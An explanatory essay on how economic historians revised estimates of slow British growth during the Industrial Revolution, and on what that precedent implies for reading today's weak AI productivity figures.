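# Slow measured growth in the British Industrial Revolution as an analogy for AI

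## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain around 1760, when manufacturers started to replace hand work with machines, which they later housed in factories and drove by steam. Historians long assumed that the national economy grew rapidly at the same time. Since the 1980s, economic historians have revised their growth estimates downwards, and they now estimate that British output per worker grew by well under half a percent a year between 1760 and 1830. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite this finding because they see a similar mismatch today. AI systems have become very capable, yet there is little clear sign of them in national productivity figures. Writers disagree about what the British case implies for AI.

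Sceptics start from the productivity figures, which measure how much an economy produces for each hour of work or other unit of input. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in growth mostly has older causes. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, is more pessimistic. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that people have to check what an AI system produces, which takes up much of the time the system saved. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) places much of the work connecting AI to productivity in a literature on why productivity growth has slowed. One estimate in that literature is that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If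 the easy discoveries are gone, AI may not bring the faster growth that its enthusiasts expect.

Some who accept this premise, including Carollo and colleagues, still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, but others may naturally conclude that no economic transformation is near. The standard reply to that conclusion uses the British figures. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, relies on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. Kishtainy suggests that anyone disappointed by today's numbers was expecting too much too soon. The economist Diane Coyle (2025) argues similarly in *Measuring AI’s economic impact* that steam and electricity both took decades to register in official statistics, that the measured gains were modest even then, and that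 it would be absurd to deny that they transformed the world.

### Three conclusions from one precedent

The most modest conclusion is that a technological revolution can be almost invisible in national statistics while it is under way. This could happen in two ways. The gains may be real but confined to industries too small to move the total, which is how Kishtainy explains the early decades of steam. Or the gains may be larger than the statistics show, and Syverson (2026) describes a version of this for AI. A firm that pays a team to reorganise its work around AI is making an investment, just as if it had paid them to put up an office building. Standard accounts would count the building as output, but they record only the cost of the reorganisation, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later the new organisation yields output from an asset that nobody counted, and measured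 productivity rises above true productivity. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that for earlier technologies the phase of understatement could last well over a decade. The difference between the two explanations matters because people may already have been much richer if the accounts missed something, but not if the industries were merely small.

Other writers use Britain's experience to estimate how long AI's effects will take to appear. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's earlier point that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, expects AI to follow the same pattern, with small gains accumulating over a long period. The usual explanation is that firms had to reorganise to benefit from new technology. Factory owners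 had to gather workers under one roof before steam was much use to them, and later owners had to rearrange their production lines for electric motors. If firms must reorganise around AI in the same way, its effects will also take decades.

The opposing view is that AI spreads faster than any of these technologies, because firms can use it on computers and networks they already own. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites work that compares the adoption of AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. Kishtainy uses Britain to counsel patience, but he also thinks AI will probably raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, since computers already took effect faster than steam. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes much further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argues that an AI system with the abilities of a human employee would spread extremely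 quickly, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and firms already take on new people all the time.

Patel concludes that the models of December 2025 were not good enough, rather than that a transformation had begun, because AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what he thought firms would pay for systems that could do knowledge workers' jobs. He calls talk of slow diffusion (the slow spread of a technology among its users) "cope". His argument points to a problem for optimists, because the British precedent is a reason to discount weak figures today only if AI shares some of the handicaps of steam. The fewer of those handicaps AI has, the more weak figures count as evidence about AI itself.

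### Britain between 1760 and 1830

In 1760 most people in Britain lived by farming or by handicraft. Industry already employed about a third of the workforce, but these people worked with hand tools, often at home. In the cloth trades a merchant brought raw material to a household, the family processed it, and the merchant sold the result. Spinning limited output, because one weaver at a handloom needed the yarn of four to eight spinners.

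James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1764 let one person spin many threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame followed at the end of the decade. It was powered by a water wheel, so spinning moved from cottages into mills. Britain imported 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1750, and its mills and workshops used 22 million in 1787 and 52 million in 1800. James Watt patented a steam engine that needed far less coal than earlier ones, and engineers later adapted it to turn a shaft, so it could drive machinery as well as pump water. Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, a fuel made from coal, and learned to turn brittle pig iron into workable wrought iron at much lower cost.

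These famous inventions transformed a few places, but most of the economy lay elsewhere. As late as the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing, and the economy also included farms, shops, transport and domestic service. Millers, bakers, brewers, tanners, and weavers of wool and linen worked much as they had before. Economic historians call this account, in which national growth was slow while technology changed rapidly in a few sectors, the Crafts-Harley view, after Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley.

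### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it rises only when the country produces more. Labour productivity is real output divided by labour, which can be measured in workers or hours. Estimates for eighteenth-century Britain usually use output per worker, because records of working hours are scarce, whereas American statisticians report output per hour. If people work longer hours, output per worker can rise while output per hour stays the same.

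Small differences in these rates add up. According to Syverson, American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% from mid-2022, and ten years at the higher rate would leave GDP per person 7% higher than ten years at the lower one. Output per hour doubles in about 32 years at 2.2% a year, but takes more than 170 years to double at 0.4%, which is still higher than some estimates for Britain before 1830.

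Labour productivity can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. To separate that from better technology and better methods, economists use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into parts:

**output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + TFP growth**

Capital here means physical assets such as machines, buildings and vehicles. The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Using them as weights assumes that firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to production. The last term, total factor productivity (TFP), is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of the inputs. Some estimates for Britain include a separate term for land.

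In an invented economy, output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours of work by 1%. Capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%. Capital therefore contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows by 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital per hour grows by 4 − 1 = 3%, and this "capital deepening" contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of labour productivity growth. TFP growth again accounts for the remaining 0.8.

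TFP is a remainder, so every mistake in measuring output, capital or labour ends up in it. It also excludes part of what an invention contributes to growth. When a mill owner buys a steam engine, the engine counts as capital, and TFP includes only the gain that capital growth doesn't explain. An invention that needs heavy investment therefore contributes through both capital and TFP.

The term "general-purpose technology", used throughout the debate, means a technology with uses across most of the economy. Kishtainy contrasts this with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Carollo and colleagues list three features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, it prompts further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. They think AI appears to have all three, as steam and electricity did.

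### Two definitions of transformative AI

Economists worried about productivity did not bring the Industrial Revolution into discussions of AI. It was there already, in the definition of one of the field's main terms. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI": roughly, AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version, which an AI system could meet in any of three ways:

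- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at a cost near that of human labour.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

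None of these mentions a rate of growth, but Open Philanthropy meant the comparison seriously. In a later note, it complained that readers kept confusing the comparison with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to something much smaller. It argued that six measures of human power and well-being changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than after any other event in recorded history, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

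Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organisation, wanted something that a forecaster could measure. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra started from the same comparison, software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and quantified that impact as growth becoming ten times faster. The factor of ten comes from historical estimates in Cotra's draft report, where world output grows by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% after 1850. Today, a tenfold increase would mean growth in world output of 20–30% a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. At that pace the world economy would double in less than four years.

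Britain in 1830 meets Karnofsky's definition, which requires a technology to set off a transition, because it already had the mills, engines and coke-fired ironworks from which the later growth came. Open Philanthropy's note suggests that the revolution's eventual impact may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, although most of it still lay ahead. That judgment relies on hindsight and is rightly tentative, but it agrees with Crafts's view in an article for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. Crafts thought the essence of the revolution was a new method of invention that raised technological progress in the long run, not rapid productivity growth in the short run. Crafts thought that AI might do something similar by making research more productive.

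Britain falls well short of the tenfold increase in growth that Cotra's rule requires. The rule concerns total output, which rises with population as well as productivity. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, so output must have grown at roughly that rate even if nobody became any richer. Ten times that is 4% a year, and no estimate of British GDP growth before 1830 reaches it. Cotra does allow for slow adoption, since the rule supposes that people use the technology wherever it would be profitable. But this makes little difference, because slow adoption was only part of the obstacle. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, steam engines were too inefficient to be worth installing in most trades.

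Whether weak productivity growth is good evidence against an AI transformation therefore depends on which transformation is meant. Growth of 2.2% a year in US output per hour is good evidence that nothing like Cotra's tenfold acceleration has arrived. It is much weaker evidence that a transition of Karnofsky's kind has not begun, because the Industrial Revolution was such a transition and British growth was slower than that in its first decades.

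## How fast did Britain grow between 1760 and 1830?

British output grew by about 0.9% a year between 1760 and 1780 and about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. The workforce grew almost as fast, so output per worker rose by only a quarter in the sixty years after 1770. Until the 1980s, the usual estimate of output growth for 1801–1830 was more than a percentage point higher. Anyone using Britain as a precedent then would have concluded that a technological revolution shows up in national output within a generation.

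In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economist Walt Rostow gave the older view its name, the "take-off". He argued that a country industrialises over two or three decades, during which investment roughly doubles as a share of national income and growth becomes self-sustaining. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

### Deane and Cole's estimates

Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, which became the standard source of figures for the period. Their figures only partly supported Rostow. As Knick Harley points out in a review essay, *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, Deane and Cole found that investment rose gradually over some seventy years, with no sudden jump in the late eighteenth century. But they also found that income per person began to grow much faster in the 1780s and 1790s and kept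 up that pace in the early nineteenth century. When Charles Feinstein used their output figures in a growth account in 1981, he calculated that output grew 2.7% a year in 1801–1830 and output per worker grew 1.3%. Capital per worker had not grown, so the whole 1.3% was TFP growth, which suggested that inventions had quickly made the entire economy more productive.

Nobody recorded national output in the eighteenth century, so Deane and Cole had to estimate it from very little evidence. They assumed that farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index, grew roughly in line with population. For the manufacturing industries that traded abroad, they used the sum of imports and exports. Growth in the index therefore speeds up in the 1740s because population growth did, and again in the 1780s because growth in foreign trade did. Harley complains that Deane and Cole sometimes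 then explained the growth by population and trade, which comes close to circular reasoning. Their estimates were also inconsistent between chapters. In their study of individual industries, textile output rose by a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled. It is hard to see how manufacturing as a whole could have grown faster than textiles, the industry that the new machines had changed most.

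### Too much cotton and iron

The other main support for the old view was an index of industrial production that the German economist Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. Hoffmann had usable records only for industries that together produced 56% of industrial output. To cover the rest, he raised the weight of every recorded industry in proportion until the weights added up to 100%. This amounted to assuming that the unrecorded industries grew as fast as the average of the recorded ones. The recorded industries included cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the others. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, calculate that the procedure in effect doubled the weight of both.

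An invented country with two industries shows how much this matters. Cotton mills produce £10 million of goods a year and leather workshops produce £90 million. Cotton output grows by 8% a year and leather output by 1%, so industrial output grows by:

**(0.10 × 8) + (0.90 × 1) = 1.7%**

Now suppose that records survive for all of the cotton mills, but only for leather workshops that produce £40 million. Cotton then makes up £10 million of the £50 million on record, or a fifth. A historian who gives it a weight of a fifth gets:

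**(0.20 × 8) + (0.80 × 1) = 2.4%**

The error grows over time because the fast-growing industry becomes a larger share of total output. Over thirty years, measured at the starting year's prices, output grows by a factor of 2.2 with the right weights and 3.1 with the wrong ones.

Harley's remedy was to leave cotton and iron at their actual size and raise only the weights of the other industries. In the example, the historian would scale up leather from £40 million to £90 million and get 1.7% again. This still assumes that the industries that left no records grew like leather, but that is easier to believe than that they grew like cotton.

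Measuring growth also requires an estimate of cotton's share of industrial output, which changed fast. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, cites a contemporary estimate for 1783 that leaves out building, food and drink. It gave cotton just under 2% of industrial output and iron 23%. Broadberry and van Leeuwen give cotton about 7% in the 1780s, with a similar share for iron, steel and machine building. Wool had 27% and leather nearly 20%. For the years after 1801, they raise cotton's share to about 15%.

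Cotton cloth also became much cheaper as output grew, but Deane and Cole seem to have kept 1801 weights in their textile index, as if cotton's price had not changed. By 1841, according to Harley, cotton made up three-quarters of that index but only about 40% of the value added by the textile industries.

Using better weights, Harley found that industrial output had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. He also concluded that industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. The second result follows from the first because historians work backwards from the middle of the nineteenth century, when records are much better, so slower growth implies a higher starting point. The revised estimates therefore imply that mid-eighteenth-century Britain was richer and more industrial than historians had thought.

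### The wrong price index

For the nineteenth century, Deane and Cole had better data. The census recorded people's occupations, though not reliably before 1841, and Deane and Cole multiplied the number of people in each broad occupational group by typical wages. They took property income from income tax records. Together these gave them national income at the prices of the time, which they divided by a price index to get real output.

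Deane and Cole adjusted for price changes with Paul Rousseaux's index of wholesale commodity prices, which fell steeply after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. But they also applied the index to trade, transport, housing and the professions, where prices depend mainly on wages and rents. For example, if the money income of shopkeepers and carriers rises by half over thirty years while commodity prices fall by a third, this method gives 1.5 ÷ 0.67 = 2.25, or growth of 2.7% a year. If the prices they charged fell by only a tenth, the correct figure is 1.5 ÷ 0.9 = 1.67, or 1.7% a year.

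Nicholas Crafts made this correction in his 1985 book *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He showed that the old method gave an implausibly high growth rate for commerce, so he assumed instead that it had grown in line with national income. He estimated growth in domestic service and government from the number of people employed, and growth in housing from the number of houses.

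Crafts also revised the estimates of farm output. Deane and Cole had assumed that each person ate the same amount of corn whatever happened to incomes and prices. Crafts instead estimated food purchases from incomes and prices. For the years after 1760, he assumed that a 1% rise in the relative price of food cut purchases by 0.8%. Food became more expensive relative to manufactured goods in the late eighteenth century, which lowered his estimate of how much people bought.

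### Later estimates

Crafts and Harley began their work separately, but Harley (2019) recalls in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that they compared notes during his sabbatical in Oxford in 1982 and found that their results fitted together. After a decade of criticism, they replied jointly in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). They now estimated that GDP had grown by 0.64% a year in 1760–1780, 1.38% in 1780–1801 and 1.90% in 1801–1830. Growth sped up gradually, over two generations, and by less than Deane and Cole had thought.

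These figures still relied on a few benchmark years and, for services, on rather bold assumptions. Stephen Broadberry, Bas van Leeuwen and three colleagues replaced them with an annual series in their book *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). Broadberry and van Leeuwen's earlier paper explains the method. For crops, they multiplied the acres sown by the yield per acre and subtracted the grain that farmers kept for seed or fed to working animals. The yields came from farm accounts and from probate inventories, which are lists of what people owned when they died. For livestock, they estimated the number of animals, the proportion that gave milk, meat or wool, and the yield of each. For industry, they used the corrected weights and new figures for iron. For services, the hardest part, they had to rely on indirect measures such as shipping tonnage, the number of country banks and the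 value of property insured against fire.

This method hardly uses money incomes, so it is a useful check on Crafts's correction. Adding up quantities did not bring back the fast growth, as it should have if Deane and Cole's choice of price index had been sound. Broadberry and van Leeuwen found that GDP grew by 0.81%, 1.54% and 1.69% a year in the same three periods. Their estimate for 1801–1830 is even lower than Crafts and Harley's, mainly because they found that farm output grew by only 0.45% a year instead of 1.18%. The two teams' estimates for industrial growth are close, at 2.59% and 2.78%.

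Industry was therefore growing quite fast by the standards of the time. But in 1801 it made up only about a third of the economy, and agriculture, which was nearly as large, was growing very slowly.

In 2017 Ryland Thomas and Nicholas Dimsdale combined these output figures with estimates of capital and working hours in a Bank of England dataset, *A Millennium of UK Data*. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Crafts used the dataset to redo Feinstein's growth account.

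### The old figures against the new

All figures are average growth rates in percent a year.

| Source and period | Output | Labour input | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: Feinstein (1981)** | | | | |
| 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **New: Crafts (2019)** | | | | |
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
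| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Labour productivity is output per worker in Feinstein's figures and output per hour in Crafts's. Crafts warns that the figures for hours are not very reliable, so the finding that output per hour did not grow between 1760 and 1780 is uncertain. The change of measure explains little of the revision after 1800, because Feinstein's count of workers and Crafts's count of hours grew at nearly the same rate. Almost all of the revision comes from the new estimate of output growth. Combining that estimate with Feinstein's own figures for capital and labour gives TFP growth of 1.62 − 1.4 = 0.22%, very close to Crafts's 0.19%.

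The growth rate of output per worker more than quadrupled after 1800 on the old figures, but on the new ones output per hour grew hardly any faster in 1800–1830 than in 1700–1760, before the water frame and Watt's engine. Total output grew more than twice as fast in the later period, mostly because many more people were working. Total hours worked grew more than three times as fast.

Output per worker also grew slowly. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) urges economists who treat the Industrial Revolution as a guide to AI's effect on wages to use the best available estimates. He sets output per worker at 100 in 1770. It reached 113.8 in 1800 and 118.7 in 1810, fell to 115.9 in 1820, and rose to 124.7 in 1830. Growth from 1770 to 1830 averaged a little under 0.4% a year. If output per worker had grown after 1800 at Feinstein's 1.3% a year, it would have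 reached about 168 by 1830.

Growth of 0.4% a year is slow by modern standards. But population growth rose from about 0.36% a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. In earlier centuries, rapid population growth had made people poorer because more workers had to share the same land. Crafts cites estimates that the older economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without real wages falling. He estimates that under those older conditions, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820.

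Later research has changed some details but not the broad picture. *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, by Crafts, uses new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had thought. Fewer workers must therefore have moved into industry afterwards than they had thought, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than they estimated in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers believed. Crafts's 2021 survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, concludes that recent research supports a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

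### Why Crafts gives two figures for TFP

TFP growth for 1800–1830 is 0.19% a year in Crafts's 2019 paper and 0.38% in his 2020 paper. Both papers have nearly the same growth rates for output, capital and labour, and both give labour a weight of 0.60, but they treat land differently.

The 2019 paper has only two inputs, so capital receives the remaining 0.40:

**1.62 − (0.40 × 1.59) − (0.60 × 1.33) = 0.19**

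The 2020 paper splits that 0.40 into 0.25 for capital and 0.15 for land:

**1.6 − (0.25 × 1.7) − (0.60 × 1.3) − (0.15 × 0.1) = 0.38**

Capital grew by about 1.6% or 1.7% a year, while the amount of land in use barely grew. The two-input version in effect treats land as if it had grown as fast as machines and buildings, so it attributes too much growth to inputs and too little to TFP. For 1770–1800, the 2020 paper gives capital and land weights of 0.20 each and finds TFP growth of 0.32%.

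The version that includes land suits the period better, since rents made up more than a fifth of national income in 1770 and still 15% in 1830. But Crafts can extend the simpler version to 2016, which lets him compare Britain's early and later growth on much the same basis.

Crafts also estimates TFP growth from real wages, profit rates and land rents instead of output. If an economy gets more from the same inputs, somebody must receive the gain, so TFP growth should equal the average growth in these three, weighted by their shares of income. For 1800–1830 this gives 0.54% a year. In theory the two methods should agree exactly, so the gap between this and the output-based 0.38% gives some idea of how rough the data are. Pol Antràs and Joachim Voth had earlier used the same approach with different data and found 0.5% for 1801–1831, as Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial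 Revolution*. All these estimates are less than half of Feinstein's 1.3%.

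## How far can the estimates be trusted, and what do they miss?

A revolution can fail to show up in growth statistics either because the total is accurate but the changing industries are too small to affect it much, or because the total is wrong and leaves out much of what people gained. Testing these explanations requires different kinds of evidence.

A national total can be correct and still hide large differences between regions, as it does for wool textiles. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) reports that British output of wool textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, or about 0.9% a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from around 20% to around 60%. These figures imply that output grew to about seven and a half times its initial level in Yorkshire, but by only a quarter in the rest of the country.

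Unrecorded gains are harder to find, and the right evidence depends on why they went unrecorded. Wages and rents can be used to detect output that historians missed, since somebody must have earned an income from it, but not improvements in quality, such as a lamp that gave better light for the same money.

### The trades that nobody counted

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson defended the older idea of a radical break, and much of their case concerns what Nicholas Crafts had left out. His sample of industries omitted food processing, distilling, metal wares, furniture, coachmaking, chemicals and engineering. It contained too many finished goods and too few of the materials that went into them, and they suspected a lot of innovation had taken place in those materials. For services, he had no direct evidence on transport, finance or shops. Because most trades cost little to set up in, they also thought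 industrial expansion probably began among many small firms, which leave few records.

The employment figures were no better. Crafts relied on tables of occupations that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had compiled mainly from burial records. Lindert warned that the error for groups as large as industry or agriculture could reach 60%, and that the numbers for shoemakers and carpenters were "little more than guesses". Burial records also seldom give an occupation for women or children, who made up a large and growing part of the manufacturing workforce. Berg and Hudson mention that the original spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel, which suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve.

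They also objected to the idea of a small modern sector surrounded by stagnant traditional trades. Cotton manufacturers spun yarn by steam in factories and sent it out to handloom weavers working at home. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some of their processes and did the rest by hand. Peter Stubs of Warrington is hard to place in any table of occupations, because in 1788 he was an innkeeper, a brewer and a maker of files, and he used the carbon in the dregs of his beer barrels to strengthen the files.

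All of this convincingly describes how people worked, but it undermines the growth rates less than it seems to. Leaving trades out makes measured growth too low only if those trades grew faster than the recorded ones. Berg and Hudson point out that the coal series behind Crafts's index falls 14–24% short of a rival series for 1750–1815. If it were always short by the same proportion, it would still give the right growth rate. If the uncounted trades made up a fifth of the economy, they would have had to grow two percentage points a year faster than everything else for decades to add 0.4 points to annual growth. That is possible, but Berg and Hudson had no figures to show it, and distilling and coachmaking are not obvious candidates for such fast growth.

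Later work has also filled some of the gaps. Broadberry and van Leeuwen used shipping tonnage and insurance values to estimate services, and historians at Cambridge have rebuilt the occupational tables. Harley reports the Cambridge finding that manufacturing already employed about two-fifths of English men by the middle of the eighteenth century, twice the share in 1600. Berg and Hudson were therefore right to distrust the old tables. When Crafts put the new occupational data into his estimates in 2014, estimated productivity growth in industry rose, but estimated growth in the whole economy remained slow, because reclassifying workers changes the measured productivity of each sector without changing the total number of workers.

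### Working from incomes instead of output

A better test of the uncounted trades would avoid counting output altogether. Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, found one in an accounting identity. Everything that a country produces ends up as income for somebody, so in real terms:

**output = (wage × labour) + (rental price of capital × capital) + (rent × land)**

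The rental price of capital is what it would cost to hire a building or a machine for a year. If output grows, then either the country is using more labour, capital and land or it is paying more for each unit of them. Growth accounting subtracts the growth of the three inputs from the growth of output. Subtracting it from the right-hand side of the identity as well leaves only the growth in payments per unit:

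**TFP growth = (labour share × growth of real wages) + (capital share × growth of the real rental price of capital) + (land share × growth of real rents)**

Antràs and Voth took manual workers' wages from a series by Charles Feinstein that covers 24 occupations or industries, which employed four out of five Britons in 1851. They took rents from a series by Gregory Clark. The rental price of capital was harder to estimate, and they built it from the price of capital goods, depreciation and the yield on government bonds because no series exists for the interest that private borrowers paid.

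They then added a fourth recipient, the government. Indirect taxes rose quickly during the wars with France, and that money would otherwise have gone to workers or owners. With taxes at 8% of national income, their sum for 1800–1830 is:

**(0.45 × 0.25) + (0.33 × 0.71) + (0.14 × 0.76) + (0.08 × 1.11) = 0.54**

TFP grew by 0.54% a year, compared with the 1.3% that Feinstein had calculated from the old output figures. For 1770–1800 the estimate is 0.27% a year. Growth in taxes accounts for about 0.21 points of that, so workers, landlords and owners of capital together gained almost nothing.

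Antràs and Voth also asked what incomes would have been if TFP had grown fast, which they defined modestly as 1% a year before 1801 and 1.5% after. They left wages and taxes as recorded, since they saw little room to revise either, and let the returns to capital and land make up the difference. Both returns would have had to rise by 49% between the 1770s and the 1800s, but on their figures the return to land rose by 8% and the return to capital fell by 11%. Between the 1800s and the 1830s both would have had to rise by another 127%, but they rose by about a quarter. If only the return to capital had been underestimated, capital's share of national income would have reached 2.8 times its 1770 level by 1830. Antràs and Voth put the 1770 share at 35%, so it would have reached 98%, leaving almost nothing for wages.

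Berg and Hudson thought that historians had underestimated productivity growth, but they also accepted a rather gloomy account of living standards. Antràs and Voth reply that these views are consistent only if labour's share of national income fell sharply. Crafts estimated in 2020 that it barely moved, from 61.0% in 1770 to 60.7% in 1830. Robert Allen's earlier estimates show a fall from 56.5% to 49.9%, but over sixty years that would allow productivity to grow only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than wages.

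The check has a serious limit, however, because Antràs and Voth had to use a price index to convert wages, rents and the cost of capital from money into real values. If the index rises half a percentage point a year too fast, real wages, rents and returns to capital grow half a point too slowly. Since the factor shares add up to one, estimated TFP growth is also half a point too low. Estimates that deflate money incomes to get output contain the same error, so the two methods can agree even when both are wrong.

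Antràs and Voth's robustness tests show that their estimate depends heavily on the price index. Changing the shares, the rents or the interest rate left TFP growth for 1800–1830 between 0.45% and 0.67%, but using an index of wholesale prices raised it to 1.26%, almost exactly the old figure. This test doesn't justify a return to the old figure, because it repeats Deane and Cole's mistake of applying wholesale prices to the whole economy. Still, the case for slow growth rests on the price indexes more than on anything else. Antràs and Voth have a good answer to the charge that historians overlooked whole trades, but their method can't show whether prices were badly measured.

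### Hours, schooling and margins of error

Hours of work are the least certain part of the record, and some of the evidence on them suggests that output per hour grew more slowly than the figures show. Voth estimated that people worked considerably longer in 1800 than in 1760, mostly because they worked more days in the year. Crafts notes in his 2019 growth accounts that these estimates would imply falling labour productivity in that period. He preferred a different series, in which total hours grew by a little under 1% a year between 1760 and 1800 while output grew by a little under 1.2%. The difference is so small that a modest upward revision to hours would turn slow growth in output per hour into decline.

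Berg and Hudson complained that growth accounts also leave out changes in the quality of labour, such as education, skill, age and intensity of work. Crafts could test only education, using new estimates of years of schooling and assuming that each extra year made a worker 6% more productive. His estimate of TFP growth for 1800–1830 fell only from 0.19% to 0.18%, because schooling had hardly changed. Nobody has a comparable series for how hard people worked.

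Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight lines to the logarithm of GDP per person, using the annual estimates of Broadberry and his colleagues. Trend growth was 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 (95% confidence interval 0.21–0.33%) and 1.03% a year from then until 1913 (0.97–1.09%). These intervals measure how precisely the trend fits the annual figures. They are far apart, so by this method growth clearly sped up.

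Those margins are narrow largely because Crafts and Mills assumed that the trend is a straight line between breaks. When they used a smoothing method that lets the trend bend from year to year, the standard errors rose to about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference in growth between any two periods was statistically significant. Taken literally, that result would mean that zero growth in the middle of the nineteenth century could not be ruled out. Crafts and Mills reasonably reject that conclusion and prefer the straight lines.

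They also chose the break dates by eye, starting from the narrative in Broadberry's book and checking that nearby years did not fit better. The break is 1822 for GDP per person and 1781 for total GDP, when trend growth rises from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. The total sped up earlier because the population was growing rapidly. David Greasley and two colleagues allowed only two breaks between 1270 and 2011, and placed them at 1582 and 1853. The year given for the start of modern growth therefore depends on which measure is used, how many breaks are allowed and how they are chosen.

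None of these intervals allows for errors in the underlying data. A confidence interval of plus or minus 0.06 points describes only how closely the annual estimates cluster around a line. If the estimates for farming or services are wrong in every year, the line will be wrong too, but the interval can be just as narrow. Antràs and Voth also calculated margins of error that account for the quality of their sources. They describe these margins as never small, but still narrow enough to rule out rapid growth.

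### The evidence of exports

In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), the economist Temin set aside national output and asked whether technical progress was as narrow as Crafts and Harley believed. He examined which goods Britain exported and interpreted the evidence using David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country exports whatever it can make more cheaply than foreigners, given its wages.

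Suppose a hat takes ten hours to make in Britain and eleven abroad, and wages are equal, so Britain exports hats. Then British cotton spinners become far more productive. Foreigners want more British cotton, demand for British workers rises, and British wages climb to 20% above foreign ones. A British hat now costs as much as twelve hours of foreign labour, and a foreign hat costs eleven. Unless British hatters have become more productive too, Britain will start to import hats.

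Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had advanced, Britain would have become an importer of most manufactured goods. Because it kept exporting nearly all of them, he concluded that hatters and many other producers must have been improving too.

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, answered with a computer model of the British economy and its foreign trade. Their model has two features that Ricardo's theory lacks. First, farming has diminishing returns, so a growing population on a fixed amount of land needs more and more imported food, which Britain must pay for with exports. Second, the model makes more realistic assumptions about demand: foreign buyers may keep buying a British good after its price rises a little, because the local version is not quite the same. With both features, Britain keeps exporting its old manufactures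 in the model even if technical progress is concentrated in a few industries.

Cotton could not easily have paid for all the food, because its price was falling so fast. Harley notes that by the late 1820s the relative price of a standard piece of printing calico was about a fifth of what it had been in the early 1780s. Prices of British exports relative to imports fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850, so foreign customers received a good part of the benefit of British inventions. When Antràs and Voth corrected for this, their basic estimate of TFP growth for 1800–1830 rose by 0.12 percentage points.

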